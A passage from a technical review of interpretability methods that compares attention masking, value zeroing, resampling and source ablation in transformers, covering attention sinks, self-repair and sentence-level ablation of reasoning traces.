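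Large models have sinks in most of their heads. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts the heads that give the first position a weight above 0.3. Llama and Mistral models normally start every text with a start-of-text token, so Peng and colleagues also ran them without it. The table gives the percentage of heads with a sink.

| Model | All layers, with start token | All layers, without | From the third layer on, with start token | From the third layer on, without |
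|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.69 | 89.40 | 95.39 | 95.35 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90.32 | 79.49 | 91.53 | 90.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.14 | 89.78 | 96.71 | 96.69 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 87.45 | 1.87 | 87.91 | 1.92 |

In the Llama models, whatever token comes first becomes the sink within two layers, even if it isn't the special start token. The causal mask lets the first position attend only to itself, so its attention output isn't mixed with information from other tokens. The early MLPs detect this and turn the vector into a very large one that points in nearly the same direction for every text. Mistral's sink depends on the start token itself. Peng and colleagues attribute this to Mistral's sliding attention window, which moves past the first position in long texts.

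GPT-2 resembles Llama in this respect. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026), erasing the first token's embedding while keeping its position information left the sink intact, but setting the query bias to zero in every layer weakened it substantially.

The first word of a prompt can therefore have two roles. In "Beats Music is owned by", "Beats" is part of the subject, and in GPT-2 it is also where the attention sink forms. Masking it removes some information about the company and forces many heads to redistribute most of their weight. If the sink has weight 0.9 and value zero, masking it makes the head's contribution from every other token ten times larger. The prediction may well collapse as a result, which looks the same as losing important content. This is probably why blocking the first position did so much damage in Geva and colleagues' knockouts. Never masking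 the first position avoids the problem but makes it impossible to test the first word.

Zeroing the value is the more direct test of whether a sink carries content. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports that zeroing the first token's value in all heads caused a negligible drop in performance. Zeroing it only in the heads that gave this token a weight above 0.75 left performance comparable to normal or slightly better. In these heads, the token is needed to absorb attention weight, but its content contributes little to performance.

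A large weight on the first token does not show that a head is doing nothing. Wang cites a distinction by Fesser and colleagues between sinks that let a head do nothing and sinks that broadcast information to other positions. Zeroing the value of a broadcasting sink would remove information the model uses.

### Value zeroing as a method

In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), Hosein Mohebbi and colleagues proposed value zeroing as a general measure of how much each token contributes to the vector a layer produces at each position. Removing a token from the layer's input would also change its key and query, and therefore the attention weights, so they set only its value vector to zero.

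The procedure works on one layer at a time. It first runs the layer normally and saves the output vector at every position. It then sets the value vector of token $j$ to zero in all heads, keeps every attention weight, and runs the rest of the layer again, including the residual connection, the normalisation and the MLP. The score of token $j$ for position $i$ is the cosine distance between the two output vectors at $i$. Repeating this for every $j$ gives a matrix of scores for the layer. A method called rollout multiplies these matrices layer by layer to give scores for the whole model.

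They evaluated the scores on BERT using sentences in which a single word determines the correct form of another. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", they hid "do" and had the model choose between "do" and "does", which depends only on "pictures". They used 4,276 such examples, half of them for testing, and BERT chose correctly 96% of the time, or 99% after fine-tuning.

The first evaluation measured how much of the total score for the hidden word went to the decisive word. Value zeroing gave the decisive word a larger share than the other methods did across the layers, while raw attention weights did worse than random scores. The second evaluation compared each layer's result with how easily a simple classifier could tell singular from plural using the vector at the hidden word. The rank correlation was 0.65 for value zeroing, 0.52 for attention weights multiplied by the length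 of the values, and 0.10 for raw weights. (After fine-tuning, these were 0.64, 0.56 and 0.08.) Gradient methods had strongly negative correlations, between −0.77 and −1.00. These figures come from a model with only 12 layers, so small differences between methods mean little.

The third evaluation is the most relevant to token ablation. Mohebbi and colleagues replaced one word at a time with an unknown-word token, measured the drop in the probability of the right answer, and correlated the drops with each method's scores for the whole model. Value zeroing did best, but its correlations were only 0.26 before fine-tuning and 0.31 after. They may be low partly because replacing a word changes both its key and its value, while value zeroing changes only the value. Rollout is also only a rough way of combining layers. Still, the scores are a weak guide to the effect of removing a word.

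In a follow-up, *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) applied the method to speech recognition. They used French words such as "livre" and "livres", which sound alike, so a model can spell them correctly only by using another word, such as the plural article "les". They zeroed the values of all of a word's audio frames together, 19 on average. In XLSR-53, which has only an encoder, the article contributed clearly to the noun's vectors in the middle layers, and a copy with random weights showed no such pattern. In the Whisper models, which also have a decoder, the spoken article contributed little. The decoder relied mostly on the article in the text it had already written.

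### Arguments for and against renormalising

The main argument for masking is that it produces an ordinary attention pattern. The weights still sum to one, so the output is an average of values the model computed. A head at the third position in a text averages over only three tokens, so later layers already receive such averages in normal use. Zeroing leaves weights that sum to less than one. If the token had a weight of 0.9, the remaining weights sum to only 0.1, and the output may be much smaller than anything the head normally produces in that context.

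An important function of the softmax denominator seems to be controlling the size of the output. In *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention*, Mongaras and Larson (2025) trained models of about 300 million parameters with the denominator replaced by the norm of the output vector. On three datasets, the loss closely matched that of ordinary softmax attention. Using a learned gate in place of the denominator gave slightly worse results and made training less stable.

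Masking also removes the influence of the key, which value zeroing leaves in place. If a token matters because it draws attention weight away from other tokens, zeroing its value won't show this effect.

On the other side, masking adds a change that doesn't come from the token's content. The difference between the two methods is

$$o_{\text{mask}} - o_{\text{zero}} = \frac{a}{1-a}\,(o - av)$$

which consists entirely of what the other tokens contribute. Nor does an average of real values always have a familiar size. In the example, the masked output of 4.0 lies between the values 0 and 5, but it is more than three times what the head produces when the sink is available.

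Wang provides indirect evidence that removing a value is different from redistributing its weight. One of Wang's gates multiplies each value by a learned factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the value's length. This is equivalent to applying the factors to the attention weights, renormalising them, and then shrinking the head's whole output. When Wang kept the renormalised weights but left out the shrinking, the benefit in training disappeared. The gate stayed almost fully open, with average factors of 0.987 to 0.999, and the loss was about the same as without a gate. Wang concludes that a gate of this kind can only move a value's weight elsewhere, not remove the value. A knockout before the softmax has the same limitation.

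*Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (Floro and Benedetto, 2026) shows how this can complicate a control. Floro and Benedetto asked models questions such as whether a festival should choose a Chinese presenter, an equally experienced Caucasian American presenter, or either one for a talk on Feng Shui. In two or three heads per model, they masked the edges by which the related identity attends to the cultural item. This reduced the cultural association's influence on the answer by 9% to 23% across eight models. As a control, they masked the corresponding edges for the unrelated identity, which raised the influence by 5% to 6% in all four instruction-tuned models.

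They take the opposite sign as evidence that the main effect is specific, and random heads from the same layers showed almost no effect, which supports this interpretation. But the control edges still moved the result by a quarter to nearly half as much as the edges of interest. The unrelated identity may normally weaken the association, or the freed weight may have gone to tokens that strengthen it. Zeroing the same weights without renormalising would help distinguish these explanations. The same problem affects their steering experiments, where they amplify the difference between a head's normal and masked outputs. This difference is $a(v - o)/(1-a)$, so they amplify the effect of renormalisation along with the token's contribution.

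A larger immediate change does not always produce a larger change in the model's final output. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) reports a clear exception in robot policies that produce an action by removing noise in several steps. Masking the start token disturbed the attention layers more, on average, than zeroing its value did, but the final action deviated less after masking in all 15 starting situations. (The average excludes tokens that gave the start token more than 99.99% of their attention in any head, because dividing by $1 - a$ becomes numerically unstable there.) Later layers and denoising steps evidently compensated better for the larger disturbance. The formulas describe only what happens inside one head, so measuring the effect on the output requires a full run.

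*Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses intermediate options that treat the score and the value as separate targets. It adds $\ln \eta$ to the sink's score, like the additive version of AtMan. It replaces the sink's value with zero, with the average value of all tokens, or with a mixture of the average and the original. Replacing the value 5 in the example with the average of 2.33 gives an output of 0.67. This keeps all the weights and shrinks the output less than zeroing does, but the result depends on which tokens go into the average.

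Running both masking and zeroing on the same edges seems best for a single token. If masking has a large effect and zeroing a small one, the token probably matters for the weight it absorbs, while the opposite pattern probably means that other tokens supply similar content.

### Attention with a different denominator

Some newer models let a head put weight on nothing. The simplest way, which Evan Miller proposed in 2023, is to add one to the softmax denominator. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss replaces the one with a number that each head learns:

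$$a_{ti} = \frac{e^{s_{ti}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{j \le t} e^{s_{tj}}}$$

This is equivalent to adding an extra token with score $b$ and a value of zero, which Wang calls a phantom. The phantom receives some of the attention weight but adds nothing to the output, so the weights of the real tokens sum to less than one.

The masking formula still holds, with $a$ as the token's weight under the new denominator, but some of the removed weight can now go to a learned sink. Suppose the head from the example has a sink that takes over most of the first token's role. The exponentials are 0.5, 2 and 1 for the tokens and 6.5 for the sink, so the weights are 0.05, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.65. The output is again 1.2. Masking the second token frees a weight of 0.2, of which about 0.16 goes to the sink and adds nothing to the output. The output falls to 0.25, as before, because that weight previously went to the first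 token. Masking the first token now raises the output only to 1.26, instead of 4.0.

A learned sink also limits how much a knockout can inflate the output. If the sink's weight is $p$ before masking, masking any set of tokens can increase the contribution of the others by at most a factor of $1/p$, which is two when $p = 0.5$. If every token is masked, the head's output is zero, whereas an ordinary softmax would be undefined because its denominator would be zero.

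Sigmoid attention has no shared denominator. As *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes it, each score passes through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so a token's weight doesn't depend on the other tokens' scores. Masking a token sets its weight to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so masking and zeroing are the same intervention. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, groups such methods as normalisation-free attention and argues that they eliminate the root cause of sinks, since tokens no longer compete for weight. Some of these methods divide the weights by a power of the text's length, which changes if a token is deleted from the prompt but not if it is masked.

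An output gate keeps the ordinary softmax weights and multiplies the head's output by a factor, which in the common design depends on the reading position. Masking a token therefore still renormalises the other weights, and the gate scales the result. Output gates are easy to confuse with sigmoid attention because they often use a sigmoid too. The table compares the designs, using a gate of 0.5 and sigmoid weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

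| Attention | Normal output | First token masked | First token zeroed | Second token masked | Second token zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1.2 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Softmax with a learned sink | 1.2 | 1.26 | 1.2 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Sigmoid | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Softmax with an output gate | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.1 |

The gated row uses the weights of a head with a sink, but a model trained with gates may not have one. Wang reports that sinks disappeared in earlier work on output gates, presumably because a head that can close its gate no longer needs a token to absorb its weight.

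Measurements of trained models agree with this. In Wang's 124-million-parameter models, a learned sink lowered the first position's share of the attention on real tokens from 6.0% to 0.5%, and the value vectors there returned to ordinary length. At 350 million parameters, that share fell from 11% to 0.7%. The learned sink's own share of all attention grew steadily with model size, from 12% in the smallest models, with 10 million parameters, to 53% at 350 million.

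The 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss shows much the same pattern. Half of its layers use a sliding window, and these put 48% of their attention on the phantom and 0.3% on the first position. The other twelve layers attend to the whole text and put 34% on the phantom. But six of those twelve still put 9% to 17% on the first position, where the value vectors are at least as long as usual. In these six layers the first token seems to supply content, so a drop after masking it would be harder to dismiss as a side effect of normalisation.

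When a model gates individual values, the value vector also needs to be measured after the gate. Wang's 124-million-parameter model with one such gate still had a sink that received 7.1% of the attention. The sink's value vector was of ordinary length until the gate suppressed it, so a researcher who measured it only before the gate would mistake the sink for a token with content.

The Hugging Face version of gpt-oss returns attention weights that leave out the learned sink, so they don't sum to one. Zeroing a weight and then rescaling the others to sum to one would remove the sink by accident. In the example, removing the second token this way would give an output of 1.33 instead of 0.25. Dividing the remaining weights by $1 - a$ avoids this error, as does masking the token's score and letting the model compute the weights.

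## Routes that remain open after attention to a token is blocked

In a full network, a token may still affect the answer after the answer position can no longer attend to it, because earlier layers have usually copied some of its content into other tokens.

### Relay through other tokens

In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language models, which process an image as a run of tokens next to the text. In one experiment on Qwen3-VL-8B, they blocked the answer position from attending to the question in all 36 layers. When the question came after the image, accuracy on 250 yes/no items fell only from 58.8% to 53.2%.

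Suppose the prompt is the question "Is the cat asleep?" followed by an instruction to answer yes or no. In an early layer, the question mark attends to "asleep" and adds some of that word's content to its own vector. The words of the instruction can do the same. In a later layer, the answer position attends to the question mark. The knockout blocks neither step. Abhinandan and colleagues describe this route in an appendix and warn that the knockout doesn't measure the answer's total access to the question.

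The accuracy figures alone are weak evidence of a relay. If guessing is right about half the time, the model was only 8.8 points above chance before the knockout, which removed 5.6 of those points. The remaining 3.2 points are about the size of the sampling error for 250 items. Stronger evidence comes from the same experiment, where accuracy didn't change at all when the answer position could not attend to the image, even though the questions can't be answered reliably without it. The question tokens came after the image and could attend to it, so they presumably passed its content on.

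The pattern reversed when the question came before the image. Blocking the question had no effect (+0.4 points), and blocking the image lowered the score by 9.6 points. Abhinandan and colleagues conclude that the answer now depends on the image edges. But those edges may also carry part of the question, since image tokens that follow a question can attend to it, and their own measurements show that a question in front of the image changes the image vectors. They also tried a broader knockout that included the relay tokens, but the results were less clean, and they treat them only as corroboration.

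### Which routes each intervention closes

A small example shows how much depends on which edges and layers the researcher chooses. Take a source, a relay and an answer position, in that order, in a network with two layers. In each layer, the relay adds 0.5 of what the source's vector holds to its own vector. The answer position adds 0.2 of what the source holds and 0.4 of what the relay holds. The source starts with one unit of content. (The example ignores MLPs, renormalisation and each position's attention to itself.)

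After the first layer, the relay holds 0.5 of the source's content and the answer position holds 0.2. In the second layer, the answer position gets another 0.2 from the source and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from the relay, for a total of 0.6. The table shows how much still reaches the answer position after each intervention.

| Layers with the intervention | Edge ablation (source to answer position) | Source ablation (source to both later positions) |
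|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Second only | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0 |

Edge ablation in both layers leaves the 0.2 that travels through the relay. Source ablation in the second layer alone comes too late, because both later positions already hold some of the content. Geva and colleagues call this problem "information leakage", and their layer windows reduce it but don't eliminate it.

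How much the indirect routes matter varies. Khan, Akhil P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, ran knockouts on Laya, a 421-million-parameter encoder that chooses between answer options. Each option has a name and a description, and the model scores each option at a marker token in front of it. They paired the names with the wrong descriptions and counted how often the model chose the option with the right name instead of the one with the right description. Their fine-tuned version did so on 75.0% of 160 test questions. Blocking each marker from attending to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 reduced the rate to 19.4%, and doing so in all 28 layers reduced it to 1.9%.

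Information about the names could also have reached the markers through the descriptions, because tokens in an encoder can attend in both directions. The 1.9% shows that almost none took that route. In this model, edge ablation in every layer removed nearly all of the names' influence. The test questions are synthetic, and the result covers only one architecture.

Only source ablation in every layer is guaranteed to close all routes in a pure transformer. Before the first layer, the vectors at later positions contain nothing from the source. If none of these positions attends to the source in the first layer, their new vectors still contain nothing from it, since the MLP and the normalisation work on each position separately. The same holds in every later layer. Positions before the source cannot pass on information from it, because the causal mask stops them from attending to it.

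The theorem by Xu and colleagues rests on the same idea but rules out only first-order influence, the effect of small changes in the token's embedding. It can't rule out more because it applies to ordinary runs, where a different token in the same place might have a different key and receive attention. Source ablation would also mask this different token, so the later vectors would be identical whatever token stood there. Neither argument covers recurrent layers.

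Setting the source's value to zero in every layer is not equivalent to the knockout used by Geva and colleagues, although they write that it has the same blocking effect. The source's key still influences every later position.

One route is outside the network, through the text of the answer. Suppose a researcher blocks attention to the source, then scores a multi-token answer that the model wrote before the block. She feeds the answer back in, so the model can use each token to predict the next. After "Wash", for example, "ington" is likely with or without the source. The first token of the answer therefore gives the cleanest measurement of the block's effect.

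### How much takes the direct route

The theorem by Xu and colleagues is part of a larger study of Sightline, a tool that predicts which inputs of a prompt a model used. Sightline examines a completed call, which consists of a prompt and the model's output. The prompt contains placeholders that a program has filled with content such as a user's query or a retrieved document. Sightline predicts whether the content of each placeholder reached the output. This includes content that the output copies or rephrases, as well as content that settled a decision, such as a yes or no.

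Sightline does this without removing anything. In a single forward pass, it records how much each head attends to the placeholder from the positions that produce the output. For each head, it takes the average and maximum of this attention, and the placeholder's share of the head's attention to the prompt, excluding the first token. For Qwen3-8B this gives 3,456 numbers per placeholder, which a logistic regression turns into a prediction.

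Xu and colleagues developed the tool on 8,105 pairs of placeholders and outputs from open-source Python projects. They tested it on 4,918 new pairs for each of four models (Qwen3-8B, Granite 4.2 3B, Gemma 4 E2B and the hybrid Nemotron 3 Nano 4B). Real users' inputs were not available, so a language model wrote plausible ones from the surrounding code. Three other models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1) then judged which placeholders had reached the output. The scores below measure agreement with the majority view of these three judges. Two of the researchers also labelled 200 pairs, and they and the three models agreed substantially (kappa = 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement).

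On the three transformers, Sightline reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for used and unused inputs) of 84.1 to 86.7. Leave-one-out removal, which deletes one placeholder at a time and measures the drop in the output's log-probability, reached 77.5 to 78.8. In a test that needed no judges, Xu and colleagues planted unique values in prompts and kept the 476 outputs that repeated them word for word. For every repeated value, Sightline identified the placeholder as used.

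These predictions use only the direct route, from the placeholder to the positions that produce the output. On Qwen3-8B, this route accounts for a median of 71% of the removal effect, which helps explain why ignoring relays did so little harm. Adding two-step routes to the regression did not improve macro-F1.

But the median means that for half of the placeholders, at least 29% of the effect took other routes. The median also covers only whole inputs to one model. A single word in the middle of a phrase may depend more on relays, because its neighbours tend to absorb its meaning in the early layers.

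### Duplicated content

Removing an input can also fail to reveal that the model used it, because a second copy of the same content may be enough to produce the answer. Xu and colleagues prove this for the ideal case where the copies are interchangeable. They note that this is an old problem in the philosophy of causation: when two causes are each sufficient, neither is necessary.

They also tested it by building 400 groups of prompts in which a value appeared once, twice or three times, together with an unrelated distractor. They kept the groups in which the output repeated the value under all three conditions, which left 216 to 289 groups per model. The test was whether each method ranked the original value above the distractor. The table gives the area under the ROC curve across the four models when the value appeared three times.

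| Method | AUROC with two extra copies |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out removal | 54.0–68.8 |
| Removing random combinations of placeholders | 64.9–90.4 |
| Replacing the value with another | 88.3–91.8 |
| Sightline | 99.0–100.0 |

Leave-one-out removal scored 92.9 to 96.6 without extra copies, so duplication causes it to fail. Replacement is less affected, probably because a changed copy contradicts the others, instead of only being absent.

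Sightline's near-perfect score shows that the output positions attend to the original value the way they attend to inputs that the model uses. The score is not a causal measurement, so it can't show which of the three copies supplied the text. If the copies are interchangeable, that question may have no answer. The safest way to ablate is to look for repeated content first and remove all copies together.

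### Self-repair

The network can also offset part of the damage from an ablation, because later components often change what they write when an earlier one is ablated. Researchers call this self-repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, list earlier examples, including "backup name movers" (heads that contribute more to a name's score when the usual heads are gone) and the "Hydra effect". According to them, the most systematic earlier study was by Rushing and Nanda (2024), who concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

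Rushing and Nanda measured it with a simple formula, which *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reproduces:

$$\Delta \text{logit} \approx -\text{DE}_{\text{head}} + \text{self-repair}$$

A logit is a token's score before the final softmax turns scores into probabilities. $\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the head's direct effect, the amount it adds directly to the answer's logit. If a head adds 1.0 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.3, self-repair made up the other 0.7. The amount of self-repair can change with training, even when the architecture stays the same. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* reports that self-repair for one head grew steadily as the model was fine-tuned on the task, until it shifted abruptly.

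Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split self-repair into its parts. They used prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and measured the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Some heads retrieve "Mary" from the prompt. Later copy-suppression heads attend to the name the model is about to predict and lower its logit. If the retrieval heads stop working, the suppression heads have less to suppress and subtract less. When the ten strongest retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL were ablated, the rest of the network recovered 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, changes in the remaining heads and MLPs for 0.51, and the final normalisation for the rest.

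Larger models made up less of the loss from ablation. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data, at the point where the ablated heads had contributed 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model made up about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost, while the 12-billion-parameter model made up only about 0.12. The same ablation can therefore look harmless in a small model and damaging in a large one, even if the heads contributed equally in both. Pythia dates from 2023 and the comparison covers a single task, so it would be rash to extrapolate to current models.

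Ahmad and colleagues argue that most of what looks like repair was already there before the ablation. They had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They varied the activation of these neurons in steps, from its normal value ($\lambda = 1$) to its value for the same statement with the opposite truth ($\lambda = -1$), and measured how much each later component $r$ contributed to the right verdict:

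$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Suppose a component has $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -2$. Normally it contributes −1, against the verdict. When the signal is gone ($\lambda = 0$), it contributes +1. The component responds to the signal in the same way throughout, but anyone who compares only these two runs will think it switched on to compensate for the lost signal. A true backup's contribution would stay constant until the damage reached some threshold.

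Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted to the results at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the results at intermediate values well, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least for these components. But Ahmad and colleagues chose the components for the words they promote or suppress, and a true/false verdict is a simple task, so their claim to have found the one explanation of self-repair is stronger than the data support.

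None of these experiments masks a token. But if the answer position can't attend to "Mary", the retrieval heads have nothing to retrieve, and the suppression heads should suppress less, as they do when the retrieval heads are ablated. The measured drop would then understate what the token contributed. A researcher can check this by holding later heads at their normal outputs during the knockout, as Gupta and colleagues did with selected heads in their ablations. The drop measured this way comes closer to the token's original contribution. Leaving the heads free to change shows how well the model performs without the token.

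### Effects that the intervention itself creates

The opposite error occurs when the disturbance from the ablation itself causes a large effect that has little to do with the token's information. This effect can come from the redistribution of attention weight or, in head and neuron ablation, from the value that replaces the original.

For example, suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false counterpart. Setting the neuron to the midpoint, 2, removes the signal that distinguishes the two statements ($\lambda = 0$ on the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use). Setting it to zero reverses the signal and doubles its normal strength ($\lambda = -2$). If the neuron's average over a dataset is 2.5, setting it to that average leaves half of the signal in place ($\lambda = 0.5$). Resampling, which takes the activation from another prompt, gives a value that occurs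 naturally but may bring in the other prompt's signal.

These methods can therefore disagree about the same neuron without any of them being wrong. Their linear law held only between −1 and 1, the range that normal text produces, and the response levelled off outside that range.

Milder replacements keep the activations closer to normal. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) replaces a head's attention weights with equal weights for all the tokens it can attend to, so the output is still an average of those tokens' actual value vectors. This tests whether the head's choice of tokens matters, but it can't isolate one token's contribution because every token keeps an equal share of the weight.

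For a single token or input, the natural equivalent is to replace it with another plausible one. In tests by Xu and colleagues, replacement was a better predictor than removal of whether a model used an input, on all four models. But the result depends on the substitute, so testing several is better than testing one. Among Qwen3-8B's most confident outputs, they found 84 inputs that had reached the output and for which one replacement changed nothing but another changed the output. For example, replacing "Tuesday" with "Wednesday" may not change an answer about weekdays and weekends, while replacing it with "Sunday" would.

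Khan and colleagues ran several control ablations, the usual safeguard. Blocking the markers from attending to a name in layers 14 to 17 lowered the rate of name-based choices from 66.9% to 16.2% on their full sample of 320 questions. Blocking the markers' attention to the question, the text or the other options, in any four-layer window, changed that rate by at most 5.9 points. The model also still worked with attention to the names blocked. When the names were returned to their proper descriptions, its accuracy was 90.0% with the block and 90.3% without it.

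Their head ablations show why that last check is needed. Ablating the 80 heads (out of 448) that seemed to promote the name most lowered name-based choices on the test questions from 75.0% to 29.4%, compared with 66.8% on average for 80 random heads. But it also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 90.3% to 41.9%. The model no longer followed the names because it could hardly do the task, not because the ablation specifically removed their effect. These ablations replaced each head's output with its average. Using zero instead made little difference for the top ten heads (65.0% against 66.9%), so the choice of replacement doesn't seem to drive the results for small sets.

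Khan and colleagues checked the knockout results with a second method that has different side effects. They copied vectors from a run with the right names into a run with the swapped ones and measured how much of the right answer's lead over its best rival came back. On the test questions, copying the marker vectors restored 3% of the lead at layer 12, 70% at layer 16 and 96% at layer 20. Copying the name vectors restored less in later layers, falling from 86% at layer 15 to 21% at layer 20. Information about the names therefore moves to the markers mostly between layers 13 and 20, where the knockouts also had their largest effects. Copying has its own problems because it mixes vectors from two different prompts, but it leaves the attention mask unchanged, so the agreement between the two methods is unlikely to be an artefact of masking. Khan and colleagues had also not expected this result,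 having predicted in writing that the model would read the names in the first third of its layers.

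## Suppressing whole sentences and passages, compared with removing the text

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before it answers. Ablating those tokens one at a time would be slow and hard to interpret, so researchers usually ablate a whole sentence and measure which later sentences depended on it. They do the same with passages in a prompt. Researchers can mask the text or delete it, and in a pure transformer these two operations are more similar than they seem.

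### Source ablation of one sentence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 48-layer reasoning model. They ran it ten times on each of 1,000 problems from the MATH dataset and chose ten problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. For each problem they kept one correct and one incorrect trace (the written chain of thought). The 20 traces average 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

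They first run the model on a finished trace and record its predictions at every token. Then they run it on the same text again, but mask all attention from later tokens to one sentence, in every layer and head. The model writes nothing new in the second run. If $D_u^{(i)}$ is the KL divergence between the two predictions for token $u$ when sentence $i$ is masked, the effect of sentence $i$ on a later sentence $j$ with $n_j$ tokens is

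$$E_{i \to j} = \frac{1}{n_j} \sum_{u \in j} \ln D_u^{(i)}$$

One extra forward pass per sentence gives the effects on all later sentences.

In one trace, the model must find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It multiplies five digits by four and gets 20. Sentence 12 proposes checking this, and by sentence 32 the model has converted the number to 419,430 in decimal, which needs only 19 binary digits. The model points out the conflict and repeats the conversion, and sentence 66 states that leading zeros don't count. The effects of sentence 12 peak at sentence 43, which states the new result, and at sentence 66. The effects of sentence 32 peak at sentence 46, where the model starts to recheck its calculation, and at sentence 59, where it accepts it. These links make sense, but this is a single trace that Bogdan and colleagues chose as an illustration.

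Source ablation in every layer blocks all paths from a sentence to later tokens inside the transformer, but it leaves in place the later text, which the model wrote when it could still attend to that sentence. For example, sentence 33 repeats the number 419,430, so later tokens can still get it from there when sentence 32 is masked. Similarly, sentence 13 proposes converting to decimal, but once the conversion is in the text, the model can follow it without the proposal.

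The later text also hides much of the effect within a sentence. Without sentence 13, the model may assign a low probability to a conversion, but after the first few words of one, the rest is easy to predict. Suppose a later sentence has 30 tokens, and masking causes a divergence of 3 at the first token and 0.01 at each of the others. The plain average is about 0.11. Averaging the logarithms, as in the formula, gives the equivalent of 0.012, which is less than for a sentence where every token has a divergence of 0.02. The formula therefore gives more weight to small changes spread over a sentence than to one large change at a decisive word.

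Bogdan and colleagues describe $E_{i \to j}$ as the direct effect of sentence $i$ on sentence $j$, but source ablation also blocks the indirect effects that pass through the sentences between them. Edge ablation from $i$ to $j$ would isolate the direct effect.

### Checking the results against resampling

Resampling lets the text change. Bogdan and colleagues stop the trace just before a sentence and have the model continue from there 100 times. They compare these continuations with others in which the original sentence is present. The importance of sentence $i$ for a later sentence $j$ is then

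$$P(j \text{ appears} \mid i) - P(j \text{ appears} \mid \text{a different sentence in place of } i)$$

A sentence counts as appearing if a continuation contains a sentence with nearly the same meaning, measured by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Replacements that are too similar to the original are discarded.

This score shows the direction of the effect, unlike a KL divergence. In a problem about the digits in page numbers, a planning sentence raised the probability of a later step by 39 percentage points. A sentence that summed up a count lowered the probability of a later recheck by 22 points.

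Bogdan and colleagues state that masking assumes the model's token predictions capture the meaning of a sentence and that the masking does not push the model into abnormal behaviour. Resampling needs neither assumption, so they used it as a check. The masking and resampling scores were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 traces, with a mean Spearman correlation of 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.27). For sentences fewer than five apart, the mean was 0.34 (0.27 to 0.40).

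They consider these correlations substantial, given that the two methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. They also expected better agreement at short range, where less of a sentence's influence passes through other sentences.

A rank correlation of 0.20 corresponds to only about 4% of shared variance in the ranks, and one of 0.34 to about 12%. Part of the correlation may also come from the distance between steps alone. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that the influence of one step on another falls quickly over the first few steps and then levels off. Any two measures that follow this pattern will be correlated, perhaps most strongly at short range, where the fall is steepest. Computing the correlation among pairs of steps the same distance apart would show whether the measures agree beyond this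 shared pattern.

The evidence seems to fit the sceptical reading better. The correlations show that masking captures a real effect, but they are too weak to show that any particular link in a trace is correct or that the second assumption holds.

### Which sentences seem important

The choice of method changes which sentences seem to matter. With resampling, Bogdan and colleagues found that the most important sentences were those that state a plan or express doubt about an earlier step. When they used an older method, interrupting the trace after each sentence and forcing the model to answer, calculations had the largest effect.

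Sentence 13 in the example had the highest importance in its trace under resampling because it sent the model towards the right answer. Forcing an immediate answer misses this, since the model has not yet done the calculation. The sentence is also absent from the five links that Bogdan and colleagues highlight in the masking results. A sentence can therefore determine the course of a trace and still have little effect when the later text stays fixed.

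In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das, Dube and a co-author (2026) overlook this when they use sentence ablation to filter out "performative" sentences, those with no bearing on the output. They had the same 14-billion-parameter model play 250 games of the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. In most traces, the model reviewed the history, identified the opponent's strategy and calculated payoffs. In one trace, removing the sentence in which the model first noticed that its opponent nearly always cooperated changed the predictions for later sentences about the opponent. A large effect like this is good evidence that the model used the sentence, but a small effect doesn't show that a sentence was performative, because it may have led the model to write the later sentences that now make it unnecessary.

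### How masking differs from deletion

Das, Dube and their co-author call their altered text a "masked trace", although their formula deletes the sentence. Masking a sentence differs less from deleting it than one might expect.

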